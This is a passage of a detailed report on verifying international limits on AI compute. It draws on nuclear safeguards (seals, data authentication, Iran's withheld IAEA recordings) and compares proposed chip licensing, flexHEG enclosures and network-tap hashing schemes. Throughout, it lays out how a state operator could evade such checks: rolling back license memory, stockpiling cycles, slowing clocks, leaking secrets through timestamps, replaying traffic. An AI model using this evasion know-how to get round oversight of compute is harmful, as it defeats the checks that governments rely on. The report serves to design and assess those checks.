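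Sandia also designs seals that report by radio. *Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption* (Coram, Hymel and colleagues), a 2014 conference paper, explicitly treats the facility's operator as an adversary who controls the network. If a seal detects tampering, it erases its keys and switches to a default key. This tells inspectors that something has happened, whereas they could only guess why a chip had simply stopped signing.

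The first version of Sandia's seal shared a secret key with the inspectors, partly because the simpler calculations saved battery power. The second version created its own signing key, but the operator could intercept the matching public key on the network and substitute another. In the third, a device that the inspectors controlled signed the seal's public key before the seal left for the facility. The seal could also carry that device's public key to verify commands from the inspectors. An AI chip would need a similar way to verify incoming epoch markers and commands to set its clock.

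This equipment encrypts its data so that the operator cannot read it, which is the reverse of what Simmons proposed. The IAEA does this because an operator who knew the exact readings and the instrument's margin of error could remove small amounts of material over a long time and keep every declaration within that margin. The IAEA accepts that states have a right to know what kind of information it transmits, but a military facility would probably insist on reading the actual data.

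Inspectors can also copy data from the operator's own instruments. The Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS), a joint project of Sandia and the European Commission, is a small box on the cable between an instrument and the operator's computer. It copies all the data on the cable without affecting the original signal. Each packet it sends to the inspectors includes a timestamp, a packet number, the box's identity and a digital signature.

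Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues report in *Testing the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)* that the prototypes passed all their tests in 2014, including runs lasting weeks or months. The developers simulated an instrument, sent data at up to 115,200 bits a second, and compared the copy with the original byte by byte. They also cut the power to the box and confirmed that the operator's signal was unaffected.

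The box might occasionally misread a bit because it and the instrument have separate clocks, which drift apart. The manufacturer of the component put the chance at much less than one percent even in the most demanding case, and months of testing never produced the error. A misread bit would usually be harmless in the last digit of a weight, but it could turn a P into a Q in a barcode. The box cannot request retransmission, because the operator's main condition was that it must never interfere. A device behind an inward-only data diode cannot request retransmission either.

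The tests provide less evidence about deliberate cheating. The time on a packet is when the data passed the box, not when the instrument made the measurement. If the operator recorded last week's weight and played it into the cable today, EDAS would give it a new date and a valid signature. Thomas and colleagues recommend connecting the box as close to the sensor as possible, which leaves less cable to tamper with. In the field trial they planned at a British nuclear fuel plant, the agreed connection was behind the weighing terminal. The terminal sent a reading only when the operator's system requested one, so the box could not copy any other readings.

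*Spent Fuel NDA Project* (Baldwin, 2014) describes the same limitation more generally. Inspectors who measure spent reactor fuel have to trust information about the fuel's identity and position, the detector's condition and several other things, and they have to know that all of it was correct at the moment of measurement. Similarly, confirming an AI chip's firmware at 9:00 and examining its workload at 10:00 would not be enough, because the operator might change the firmware in between.

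Baldwin also points out that inspectors will insist on receiving the operator's declaration before sharing their own measurements. Otherwise the operator could adjust the declaration to match. An AI verifier could likewise ask for a commitment to the chips' log before revealing what its cameras and power meters had recorded.

### Iran's withheld recordings

This equipment is useful only if inspectors eventually receive the data. In February 2021, Iran stopped applying the additional monitoring measures it had accepted under its 2015 nuclear deal with the major powers. On 21 February it agreed with the IAEA that some of the agency's cameras and other instruments could continue recording for up to three months, but Iran would keep the recordings. Iran said it would hand them over if the United States lifted its sanctions and would otherwise erase them.

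The IAEA and Iran extended the arrangement by a month in May, and it lapsed on 24 June without a replacement. On 12 September they agreed that inspectors could service the equipment and change its storage media. The used media would stay in Iran, sealed by both the IAEA and Iran's atomic energy organization.

In June 2021, somebody attacked a workshop at Karaj, Iran, that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran removed the four IAEA cameras there. When it showed them to inspectors in September, one was wrecked and its storage medium was missing. Iran blamed the attack. The inspectors could see that a recording was missing, but they could not tell from the gap what it would have contained.

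On 8 June 2022, the IAEA's board criticized Iran for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Within days, Iran had 27 cameras and other monitoring equipment removed. About 40 cameras required by its basic safeguards agreement remained. The IAEA later reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges and heavy water, and would not be able to restore it.

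Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, which withdrew its inspectors in early July. Inspectors later returned to some undamaged sites, but in November 2025 the agency reported that it still could not verify the uranium at the bombed ones. Before the attacks, it had estimated that Iran held about 441 kilograms enriched to 60%, close to the level used in weapons.

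Iran did not have to forge a signature or change a clock to do any of this. From February 2021 to June 2022, the cameras may have produced an accurate and correctly dated record of almost everything in their view, but the IAEA could draw no assurance from a record it could not see. A hash-linked log of AI verdicts would be equally useless while the operator held it. Daily hashes sent outside would have stopped Iran from altering the recordings later undetected, but they would not have shown the IAEA what the cameras had recorded.

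A log also becomes less useful the later it arrives. A recording from 2021 might show how many centrifuges left a workshop that year, but not where they are now. An AI treaty should therefore set a deadline for handing over the log and specify the consequences of missing it. The draft treaty's rule that operators must power down chips when monitoring gives too little assurance could apply here. A state determined to withhold its log might ignore that rule too, but other governments would at least know of the violation on the day of the deadline.

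### Where the comparison fails

Seals and cameras would transfer well to the hardware in a data center. The IAEA's electronic seals can work in chains of up to 32, so 40 chains would cover the example facility's 1,250 servers with one seal each. If the operator took 500 accelerators away for a ten-day training run, the seals on their servers would record the time of each opening. Repairs would not have to wait for inspectors, because the IAEA lets an operator attach one of these seals itself, provided that inspectors check it before anyone removes it.

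A seal detects one event, the opening of its loop, and the result needs no interpretation. Ten thousand accelerators might run millions of jobs between inspections without anyone touching a server. Whether one of those jobs was part of a banned training run depends on what it computed, which no seal or camera can observe. The verifier would need the chips to report what they computed, or other instruments such as taps on the network between servers.

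Speed is another difference. Inspectors can set the time between camera images based on the known time it takes to move a heavy container. An operator can replace a program in minutes or less, so an interval that suits a spent fuel pool would be far too long for a chip that monitors its own workload.

When their records fail, nuclear inspectors can also check the material itself. If a seal breaks, they can often recount the containers, weigh them and analyze samples. This could show whether any material was missing, though not what happened during the gap. Computing leaves no such material to check. A trained model is evidence of a past training run, but the operator can copy it to a drive, hide the drive and erase the original.

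The test ban has an even greater advantage over AI monitoring, because stations in other countries can detect a large explosion even if the host falsifies data from its own station. A training run might show up from outside as heavy electricity use, but so would many permitted uses of the same chips.

Finally, nearly all the IAEA's experience comes from civil facilities. The nuclear-armed states that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty do not have to open their weapons plants to IAEA inspectors. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles did place American inspectors at a military site, a Soviet missile factory, where they checked what came out through a monitored gate but did not inspect the work inside.

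## Proposed designs that trust the AI chip to keep time or count

Seals and cameras cannot show what an AI chip computed, so several researchers have proposed putting a meter, counter or clock inside the chip to limit or record its work. Their papers are design studies with very few test results. The earliest designs were meant to enforce American export controls, mainly against smugglers and companies, while later papers also consider evasion by a state with its own laboratories.

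### Offline licensing

Under *offline licensing*, a chip works only while it has a digital license with some allowance left. Reports from RAND and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, proposed the idea in January 2024. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal version that a manufacturer could add to existing chips through a firmware update.

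A license in this design is a small file, signed by a regulator, that names one chip and gives a license number and a number of clock cycles. The chip uses it as follows:

1. When the chip starts, or its allowance runs out, it looks in its memory for a license.
2. It checks the signature and the chip's identity, and confirms that the license number is higher than any it has used before.
3. It records the new number and adds the allowance to its meter.
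4. The meter counts down with every clock cycle. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another license.

Petrie's example license allows 10¹⁵ cycles. An accelerator running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use that up in about 7.7 days, so each chip in the example facility would need 12 such licenses to run continuously between inspections.

An operator can make a 90-day license last longer by slowing the chip's clock, but a license for a fixed number of cycles allows the same amount of work at any clock speed. However, unused cycle licenses don't expire. An operator could switch its chips off for a month, save the licenses, and use them after the regulator had stopped issuing new ones. To discourage this stockpiling, Petrie suggests that the regulator demand signed evidence from each chip that it has used its earlier licenses.

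The operator might also try to reuse a license by rolling back the memory that holds the highest license number. To prevent this, Petrie would record each license in the one-time fuses that already stop a chip from loading outdated firmware.

A chip may have only tens or hundreds of these fuse bits to spare. If each license burns one bit, 100 bits would last about two years with 7.7-day licenses, or almost 25 years with 90-day ones. Restarts would shorten both times, because a chip loses the rest of its license when the power goes off. A chip restarted every day would run out of bits in just over three months.

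Petrie offers a fallback for chips without spare secure memory. Each time the chip starts, it generates a request containing a nonce, and the regulator signs it. In an air-gapped facility, every restart would require a courier. If the journey took a day each way, a power cut would leave all 10,000 chips idle for at least two days.

Numbered licenses work better with an air gap. The operator sends the regulator a list of its chips' identities once. After that, only licenses need to cross the gap, and they all go inward.

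Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six, but did not report building either. Nvidia's public description of the H100 mentions protection against old firmware, which implies that the chip has some secure memory but doesn't indicate how much of it is free. The closest product on sale is Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licenses to unlock certain functions of their chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites it as a commercial precedent. The product shows that chips can check licenses in practice, but an ordinary customer has much less reason to defeat the check than a state with a secret military program.

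### What a license shows about past use

A license only allows a chip to do more and, unlike a verdict, doesn't report what the chip has done. A chip with a valid license could use its entire allowance on a banned training run, and Petrie's basic design includes no way for the regulator to find out.

If the meter is sound, the verifier knows that a chip has done no more work than its issued licenses allow, whatever its log contains. The verifier also knows that the chip did that work after the regulator signed the license, so a license sets an earliest time for the computation but no latest time. The chip could also copy the signature on each new license into its log as an epoch marker.

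The limit on total work is a loose one. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the example facility's chips averaged 40% of that, 90 days of licenses would allow

10,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide pause on the largest training runs and gives 10²⁵ operations as an example of an initial ceiling. The facility would reach that ceiling in about 29 days. A verifier that relied on licenses alone would have to issue licenses lasting less than a month, and would still need a way to know that the operator had not used several of them for one long run. The paper includes offline licensing among its tools for a pause, but cautions that mechanisms requiring new hardware may not be ready to deploy.

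### Thousands of locks in one chip

A license check in firmware gives an attacker a single target. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into each accelerator. Each block performs a simple function the chip needs, such as sending data left or right, and stops performing it without a license. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use roughly 0.5% of the transistors on a chip with 80 billion.

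Each block works independently and generates its own random 128-bit nonce, which the chip's owner passes to whoever authorizes the chip's use. The authorizer signs the nonce and returns the signature as a license. The block checks the signature against a public key built into the circuit and increases its allowance, which then falls by one with every operation. When the power goes off, the allowance returns to zero. The operator would gain nothing by restoring old memory, because the block keeps no license record to roll back.

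A license would work twice only if some block produced a nonce that the authorizer had already signed. Petrie puts the chance of a new nonce matching an old one at about 10⁻²⁵, assuming 36 trillion earlier licenses. But the inputs in the paper are 1,000 blocks per chip, a million chips, and two licenses a day for five years, which give

1,000 × 1,000,000 × 2 × 5 × 365 = 3.65 trillion licenses.

Dividing by the 2¹²⁸ possible nonces gives a chance of about 1.1 × 10⁻²⁶. The printed total would be right for 10,000 blocks per chip, which Petrie uses elsewhere in the paper. The chance is negligible with either total. An operator would do better to tamper with the random number generator so that it repeats its output. Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness to make this harder.

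Another version of the block needs no randomness. It combines a permanent identity with a count of the licenses it has used, and burns one bit for each license. Daily licenses for five years would take 1,826 bits, and Petrie allows 2,000, which leaves enough for about 170 restarts. Burning a bit requires a high-voltage supply from outside the block, which an attacker might disable. The block should therefore confirm that the bit has burned before it accepts the license.

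The main design uses ECDSA signatures, and nobody could change the algorithm after manufacture. If the operator learned to forge those signatures, it could license its own chips forever. Petrie recommends giving each chip several kinds of block that use different algorithms, including some that use no cryptography.

A block without cryptography would share 10,000 secret bits with the authorizer. Each nonce would specify 50 of them, which the license would have to supply. After 100 licenses, an eavesdropper would know at most half the secret and would still have to guess about 25 bits of the next license. At one guess a second, trying every combination would take about a year. Monthly licenses would use 60 of the 100 in five years, leaving 40 for restarts.

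### The courier's load

Petrie acknowledges that air-gapped data centers may object to sending nonces out, and estimates the output at about 10 kilobytes. With 10,000 blocks on a chip it would be 160. For the example facility, one renewal would involve

10,000 chips × 10,000 blocks = 100 million nonces,

or 1.6 gigabytes at 16 bytes each. The signatures, at 64 bytes each, would add up to 6.4 gigabytes on the return journey.

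| Design | What leaves at each renewal | What enters | After a power cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered licenses, 2024 | Nothing, once the regulator has the list of chips | About 1 megabyte, at 100 bytes per license | Chips use their next stored license |
| New request at each start, 2024 | About 160 kilobytes, with 16 random bytes per chip | About 1 megabyte | Chips wait for a courier |
| Blocks with random nonces, 2025 | 1.6 gigabytes | 6.4 gigabytes | Chips wait for a courier |
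| Blocks that count licenses, 2025 | Nothing, if the authorizer can predict each count | 6.4 gigabytes | Chips use their next stored license |

A security officer would have good reason to stop the 1.6 gigabytes of random numbers, because they might hide secrets and the operator could not recompute them as it could a daily hash.

A Merkle tree could reduce the outgoing data to 32 bytes, although Petrie does not propose one. The authorizer would sign the root, and each block would check the signature and the 27 hashes connecting its nonce to the root. The signed message would also have to limit the number of places in the tree, or the operator could add nonces from undeclared chips. Even without a tree, the authorizer can control only how many blocks it licenses, because the nonces carry no signature to show which chips they came from.

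### A statement that covers the whole period

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne et al., 2025) proposes a device, called flexHEG, that could report on past use as well as limit future use. A sealed enclosure holds the accelerator and a small "guarantee processor" that monitors the data going in and out. If anyone breaks in, the device erases its keys. The guarantee processor could sign a statement that certain chips had followed a given set of rules in all their work up to a stated time. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that a government or military data center could be entirely air-gapped and release only minimal statements of this kind.

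A single statement covering the whole period would make the timing problem much easier. On day 90, the inspectors could bring a nonce and have every device sign it together with a statement that the device had complied since manufacture. That statement would cover day 30, so nobody would need to date a separate verdict for that day, and the operator would gain nothing by backdating. The device would have to permanently record that a violation had occurred, but it could do so by burning one fuse at the first violation.

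The statement would still cover only the work the guarantee processor could observe. Petrie and colleagues suggest adding up the work the devices report and comparing it with the chips' total capacity. If the example facility's records accounted for only 80 of the 90 days, 100,000 chip-days would be missing. Aarne and Petrie also suggest that each device log when it gains and loses power, so that inspectors could ask about the gaps. Both checks need a measure of elapsed time, and a device can time its own power cuts only if its clock keeps running through them.

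Deciding automatically whether a workload broke a rule is even harder. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that it would take about 20 person-years just to create a language for describing workloads and a system for checking the descriptions. They mention an existing prototype that measures power use at high resolution. The complete system is still a research plan, with a suggested budget of $10 million to $100 million and a goal of being ready for large-scale deployment by 2027.

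### Rules that expire, and the clock they need

A disconnected chip cannot check whether governments have agreed on new rules since its last update. Under the flexHEG proposals, each set of rules would therefore expire after a set period, such as three months, or perhaps one month for the earliest versions. The device would then lock until somebody installed an update. Inspectors could bring updates on their visits every 90 days, or the facility could receive them through an inward-only data diode.

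This kind of expiry depends on a clock. If the operator slowed the clock by 10%, rules meant to last 90 days would last 100. If the clock stopped whenever the power was off, a state could keep chips in a warehouse for years and then switch them on with their old, more permissive rules. Petrie and Aarne consider counting cycles instead, but an operator could save up cycles by leaving chips idle, so they suggest requiring usage reports as well.

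The proposed requirements for flexHEG include accurate timekeeping, with a reliable real-time clock in the guarantee processor. O'Gara and colleagues list real-time clocks, monotonic counters and secure meters among the components that hardware verification might use. They want researchers to test existing components against much more determined attackers than their designers had in mind.

An ordinary quartz clock, calibrated at the factory, would be accurate enough for a 90-day expiry, but protecting it would be harder. The oscillator and a battery would have to be inside the sealed enclosure, and the owner should have no command for setting the time. An enclosure that erases its keys when opened probably needs a battery anyway, so the clock could share it. The device should lock if the battery fails, or the operator could stop the clock by draining the battery. A treaty should also require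 testers to attack the sealed clock, as researchers did with Triad.

### Chips that rivals would both have to trust

An agreement between the United States and China would require each country to trust reports from chips that the other might have designed or made. China might suspect that an American chip contained a hidden off-switch, and the United States might suspect that a Chinese chip would report compliance regardless of what it did. A clock would be a good place for a back door, because a small circuit that slowed it on a secret command could go undetected in ordinary tests. Publishing the chip's design would not rule out a back door, since the manufactured chip might differ from the design.

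Aarne and Petrie take this objection seriously. They mention speculation that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, and point out that physical protections are even harder to check for such flaws than cryptography. They suggest that rival states develop the design together and justify every choice, then supervise production and take apart a random sample of the finished devices. If a manufacturer compromises *n* devices and inspectors examine one in 1,000, the chance that they pick at least one bad device is

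1 − 0.999ⁿ.

The chance of detection is 39% for 500 bad devices, 63% for 1,000, and above 99.99% if every device in the example facility is bad. Sampling therefore works best against cheating on the large scale that the biggest training runs require. The percentages also assume that the inspectors would recognize the flaw when they saw it.

Factory tests cannot reveal what an operator later does to a chip, so Aarne and Petrie rely on tamper-evident enclosures, cameras and random inspections of installed devices. They expect inspections to be necessary at first, because nobody could assume an early enclosure would withstand an owner with unlimited access to it. A trusted clock could therefore reduce the number of visits to a military site but would not eliminate them.

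Each side could also supply its own guarantee processor, with the device locking if the two disagree. Clocks could work the same way, with an American and a Chinese clock in one enclosure and both readings in every verdict. Neither government would have to trust the other's clock, although both would have to trust the enclosure. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting two enclosures, one from each side. But automatic locking would let either side's component sabotage the other's chips, a risk Petrie and Aarne acknowledge. If the clocks disagreed, it would be safer to report the disagreement and let inspectors investigate.

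These replies are fairly convincing for new chips that both sides have watched from design to delivery, but much less so for chips already in data centers. Petrie and Aarne estimate that built-in flexHEG hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace other accelerators in the most advanced AI development, counting from when a manufacturer began serious work on it.

### Renewal instead of constant contact

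Petrie and Aarne describe a way to combine licenses with reports, in which a chip gets its next license only after auditors receive evidence that past use was compliant. At the example facility, the inspectors could check the log and seals on day 90, have every chip sign a nonce, and only then hand over licenses for the next 90 days. The facility would not need a connection between visits.

Such an arrangement would have given the IAEA more leverage over Iran, which withheld camera recordings from the agency while its centrifuges kept running. If an operator withheld its chips' log, the chips would soon stop working, without governments having to agree on a punishment.

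The cost is delay. An operator that starts cheating on day 1 could have 90 days before anyone finds out. Aarne and Petrie use a simple two-player model to show why this matters. If staying in the agreement is worth 1 to each state, neither gains by cheating as long as

*W* × (1 − *D*) × *P* < 1.

Here *W* is the value of winning an AI race, *D* is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe for both states, and *P* is the chance that the first state to cheat goes on to win. If *W* is 1.5 and *D* is 10%, the agreement is stable when *P* is below 74%. Quick detection should keep *P* close to 50%, while a long head start would raise it. The model does not relate the length of the head start to *P*, so it cannot show whether 90 days is too long. The same delay would matter more if AI were advancing faster. Shorter licenses would reduce the head start but require more visits and more expiry dates.

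### When a license expires in a crisis

One of those expiry dates might fall during a military standoff between the two governments that must approve the renewal. If the inspectors could not travel, or the rival refused to sign, all 10,000 chips would stop. If the chips were supporting air defense or intelligence analysis, the rival would have weakened its opponent by doing nothing. Aarne and Petrie describe a more dangerous case, in which a state finds a way around the controls on its own chips and then refuses to sign updates for everyone else's chips.

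If the security blocks use random nonces, an attack on the power supply could shut down the chips at any time. Every allowance would return to zero, even if the authorizer had signed new licenses the day before, and the chips would stay off until a courier took new nonces out of the facility and brought back the signatures. Petrie recommends licenses that last for days, with satellite links or physical delivery for emergencies. These would help if a network failed, but not if a government refused to sign.

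A government that foresaw this problem might reject the agreement, hide some unlicensed chips, or prepare a way to bypass the controls. Aarne and Petrie consider letting any approving state extend the current rules by itself. The facility's own government could then always keep its chips running, but the expiry date would no longer restrain it. It could also sign an extension in secret and keep some of its data centers under the old rules after everyone else had adopted stricter ones. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each state's signing key inside a device that numbers every signature and prevents conflicting ones, though they leave the details to future research.

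Expired chips could instead fall back to a limited set of permitted tasks, such as running approved models but not training new ones. This might suit a military in a crisis, when it would probably need its existing models more urgently than new ones. But the fallback rules would have to be permanent, so nobody could reliably fix a mistake in them later. Aarne and Petrie also think such rules would be too difficult for early versions of flexHEG.

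Inspectors could also leave a sealed reserve of emergency licenses on site. This would work with numbered licenses, which the regulator can sign in advance, but not with random nonces, which do not exist until the chip generates them. At the next visit, a broken seal would show that the operator had used the reserve. But 30 days of emergency licenses would allow about 10²⁵ operations at the example facility, so the reserve could be enough for a banned training run.

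A military would probably find it easier to accept chips that only report on their work, because those chips would keep running if a report was late. The other governments would then have to decide how to respond to the missing report, possibly during the same crisis.

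## Proposed designs that keep time outside the AI chip

Another group of designs leaves the AI chip unchanged. A simple device on the facility's cables hashes the data passing through them, and the recipient records when the hashes arrive. An operator gains nothing by setting back a chip's clock, because the dates don't come from that clock.

A *network tap* is a device that copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. Taps are common in finance, and the German stock exchange uses 60 of them to copy and timestamp trading data. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working draft by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adapts them to arms control. Cankaya doubts that rival states could trust the same complex chip, so each side would use its own processors and check the other's output. They would share only simple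 optical parts, such as a splitter that sends the light from one glass fiber into two.

### One record, from the cable to the sealed room

Suppose military analysts use an AI model that runs at the example facility, and on day 30 one of them asks it to summarize a document. The analyst works inside the fence but outside the cluster of AI chips, so the question and the answer both cross a cable with a tap on it. Cankaya's system would handle them as follows:

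1. The tap copies everything on the cable, including file transfers and maintenance commands, without picking out the analyst's question.
2. It hashes the contents of a group of packets, the small blocks in which networks send data, and sends out only the hash.
3. A splitter gives the operator and the verifier identical copies of the hash, and each records the time of arrival.
4. The operator computes the same hash from its own copy of the traffic, which confirms that the tap sent nothing else.
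5. The operator keeps the traffic, along with a list of what each series of hashes covers.

Months later, the verifier may pick that hash at random and challenge the operator to account for it. The operator must then send the original traffic into a sealed room inside the facility. The room contains at least three small computer clusters from different supply chains. The operator trusts one, the verifier another, and a third party the last.

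Each cluster checks the traffic against the hash, reassembles the question and answer, and reruns the model on the question. For the answers to match exactly, the operator must have logged details such as the software version and how many requests the chips processed together. Each cluster then checks whether the work broke a rule. Nothing leaves the room unless all the clusters agree. If there is no problem, the output may be only the hash that the verifier challenged.

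If the operator cannot produce traffic that matches the hash, it fails the challenge. If the model gives a different answer the second time, the operator's records may be false or the equipment may be faulty, so the parties have to investigate. By Cankaya's figures, 300 random challenges would have a 95% chance of exposing an operator that had falsified 1% of its records.

The chips sign nothing in this system, because the sealed room produces the verdict. When the room reaches a verdict on day 90 about work done on day 30, it makes the finding on day 90 rather than re-signing an old one. It uses data that the operator has been unable to change since the hash arrived on day 30.

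### Why the taps do not send the time

*The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note by Cankaya that preceded the overview, proposed taps that timestamp, hash and sign the traffic. The overview drops the timestamps because their last digits could carry secrets. The operator can check a hash exactly by recomputing it, but can check a tap's timestamp only as precisely as its own clock allows.

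If a tap stamps each hash to the nearest nanosecond but the operator can check the time only to the nearest microsecond, the last three digits of each timestamp can carry about 10 bits of hidden data. At one hash a second, a malicious tap could send the verifier about 108 kilobytes of secrets a day, or a 256-bit encryption key in 26 seconds.

Recording when a hash arrives avoids this problem and still tells the verifier the latest time the traffic could have been created. If a hash reaches the verifier at noon on day 30, the traffic it was computed from existed by then, regardless of what the facility's clocks show. The operator's own record of the arrival also gives it some protection if the verifier later accuses it of sending a hash late.

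The arrival time does not prove that the work was recent. The operator could save harmless traffic from day 10 and send it through the tap again on day 50. Identical packets in identical groups would produce a hash that the verifier already had, but changing a single character would produce a new one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests making a workload's results depend on a value that the verifier supplies. For example, the value could determine the random choices that a model makes as it writes. With a new value every day, the verifier would know the earliest time that each piece of work could have been done, as well as the latest, which the arrival time gives.

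### How stopping leaks blurs the time

A tap that sends only correct hashes could still leak information through its timing. For example, it might send a hash slightly early to signal a 0 and slightly late to signal a 1. Cankaya proposes passing the hashes through a device that the operator controls. The device converts the light carrying them into an electrical signal and back into new light, which removes any message hidden in the original beam. It also sends the hashes in batches or after random delays, which removes any message hidden in their timing. A splitter returns a copy of the hashes to the verifier's tap, so the tap can detect any that the operator has changed.

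The operator now decides when the hashes leave, so they arrive later than they otherwise would. If the operator may hold a hash for up to *D*, and the hash arrives at time *b*, then the traffic crossed the tap at some time *t* with

*b* − *D* ≤ *t* ≤ *b*.

The upper limit holds whatever the operator does. The lower limit holds only if the operator respects the maximum delay and the tap hashes traffic as it passes. If the hashes leave in hourly batches, the verifier can date the traffic only to within an hour, which is more than precise enough for daily verdicts. Fixed batches seem safer than random delays because the verifier would notice a late batch but could mistake a long delay for a normal random one.

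A dishonest tap could still leak a little information by deliberately sending a wrong hash. The operator would block it, and the verifier would learn one bit from the gap. Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree in advance on how many such faults to tolerate. If the facility sent one message a day and the limit were three faults in 90 days, a tap could convey at most about 17 bits through its choice of days. That is far too little for an encryption key, but it might be enough to answer a few yes-or-no questions about a secret program.

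### The Oxford gateway

In April 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026). It describes a related design in which a gateway would hash all traffic entering and leaving an AI cluster. As in the overview, the operator and the verifier each record when the hashes arrive, so each relies only on its own clock.

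The gateway also changes the traffic, because an operator might hide the results of banned work in messages that look innocent. It overwrites the parts of each packet that the sender could have chosen freely, replacing them with random numbers to which both sides contribute. It holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule. With a 10-millisecond schedule on a 100-gigabit link, an operator could still send about 19 bits per interval, or roughly 1,900 bits a second, by varying the number of packets. Fixing the number of packets for each connection would remove most of this capacity.

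The two sides also have to agree on how much traffic each hash covers, from a single packet to a month's worth. A monthly hash would date the traffic only roughly, and a challenge to it would mean rerunning a month of work. Hashing small groups and combining the results in a Merkle tree would avoid that long rerun, since one root could cover a whole day while a challenge covered only one group.

Very small groups have a different drawback, because the verifier could guess what they contain. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a model's vocabulary may contain only about 200,000 of them. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialized chip could guess any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing about 100 packets together.

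The operator has to store everything it might later need to produce. Under the proposal's worst-case assumptions, the example facility's 10,000 chips would send out about 31 petabytes in 90 days, enough to fill roughly 1,100 large hard drives. This is a small expense for such a facility, and more efficient formats would reduce it considerably.

### Taps and sensors closer to the chips

A tap at the edge of the cluster can miss work done inside it. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their gateway would directly prevent only the smuggling out of hidden work's results, not the work itself. If the example facility's declared work used 60% of its capacity, 360,000 of the 900,000 chip-days between visits would be unexplained, even if the verifier had dated all the traffic to the second.

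Baker and colleagues would put taps closer to the chips, such as on the cables between servers. A large training run spread over many servers has to send data through these cables constantly. The taps would keep random samples of the data instead of hashing all of it. At 100 gigabytes a second, the full data would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. A second set of devices would measure electricity use and other physical signs of activity, which could reveal chips doing more work than the operator had declared.

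These devices would often have no internet connection, to reassure the operator, so they would suit a sealed site better than a gateway with a live link. But the tap procedure that Baker and colleagues sketch has no step for recording the time. If the devices were offline, somebody would have to give them a clock or collect their data often.

Cankaya's overview includes an optional check on what a server holds in its memory at a given moment. A device outside the server requests an unpredictable part of the data that should be there and times the reply, so the clock is again outside the AI chip. Reading local memory takes 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while fetching the data from another server takes one or two microseconds, so a slow reply suggests the data was somewhere else. However, Cankaya knows of no demonstration that such a device can distinguish one server's memory from another's over a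 network.

### What researchers have tested

The case for recording arrival times is strong and mostly logical, since the verifier cannot receive the hash of something that does not yet exist. The evidence that the equipment would work is much weaker.

Cankaya and colleagues have simulated their gateway in software at about 39 megabits a second, more than 2,500 times slower than a single 100-gigabit link, and they say it still needs testing in hardware. Many of its parts exist separately. Hashing chips are fast enough, and researchers at Rice University have programmed a network switch to remove hidden messages from traffic at full speed, though they assumed that one party could be trusted to run it. Nobody has yet settled how the gateway's rival processors should raise an alarm when they disagree, if one side may want to suppress it.

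The most relevant hardware tests concern a different mechanism, which limits the speed of AI accelerators' connections. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which these limits distinguished training from ordinary use. It also describes a 2026 prototype by the engineering company Amodo that imposes them on trays of servers. These results suggest that equipment on the cables can constrain what AI chips do, but they don't show how well that equipment could date a record. Baker and colleagues say that developers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies in their report.

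### When hashes may not leave continuously

Both the overview and the Oxford design assume that hashes flow continuously to the verifier, which a classified site might forbid. The overview also leaves open where the verifier's equipment should sit, including whether a stand-in for the verifier could be near or inside the facility. At a sealed site, that location determines whose clock dates the records and how easily the operator could interfere with the clock.

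The verifier could place a sealed recorder inside the facility to store each hash with its time of arrival. Nothing would leave the building between visits. At one hash a second, 90 days of hashes would take up 249 megabytes. Inspectors could check them on site and take away only a 32-byte root, so the recorder would never have to leave.

This arrangement still needs a trusted clock, but one that is much easier to provide because it sits in a recorder the verifier can build itself. An ordinary quartz clock sealed inside would stay accurate to within minutes. However, the operator would have the recorder unsupervised for 90 days. If it went missing and the operator blamed sabotage, as Iran did when a recording disappeared at Karaj, the verifier would lose every date since the last visit.

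With a one-way link, the site could instead release one 32-byte root a day, or 2,880 bytes between visits. The link could be a data diode pointing outward or an officer who reads the root over the telephone. The operator can check each root before it goes out, and sending it at a fixed hour ensures that the timing reveals nothing. The taps' signatures should stay inside the site, because a signature can contain a hidden message. Inspectors could check the signatures against the daily roots at the next visit.

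The verifier would then know on day 31, by its own clock, that the traffic from day 30 existed, and no later damage inside the facility could change that. The verifier could confirm receipt by publishing each root, which the operator could look up from any connected computer outside the facility.

If the site releases nothing until the inspectors arrive, the taps can still number and sign their hashes, so the inspectors would know the order of the records. But the operator might bypass the taps for ten days, carry out a banned run, and then send ten days' worth of invented questions through them on day 89. The invented work would have to pass a rerun, so the operator would need to actually run it, perhaps at high speed. Daily roots or a recorder would reveal both the ten quiet days and the sudden rush.

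| Arrangement | When traffic from day 30 must have existed | Possible leak | If the operator cuts the link |
|---|---|---|---|
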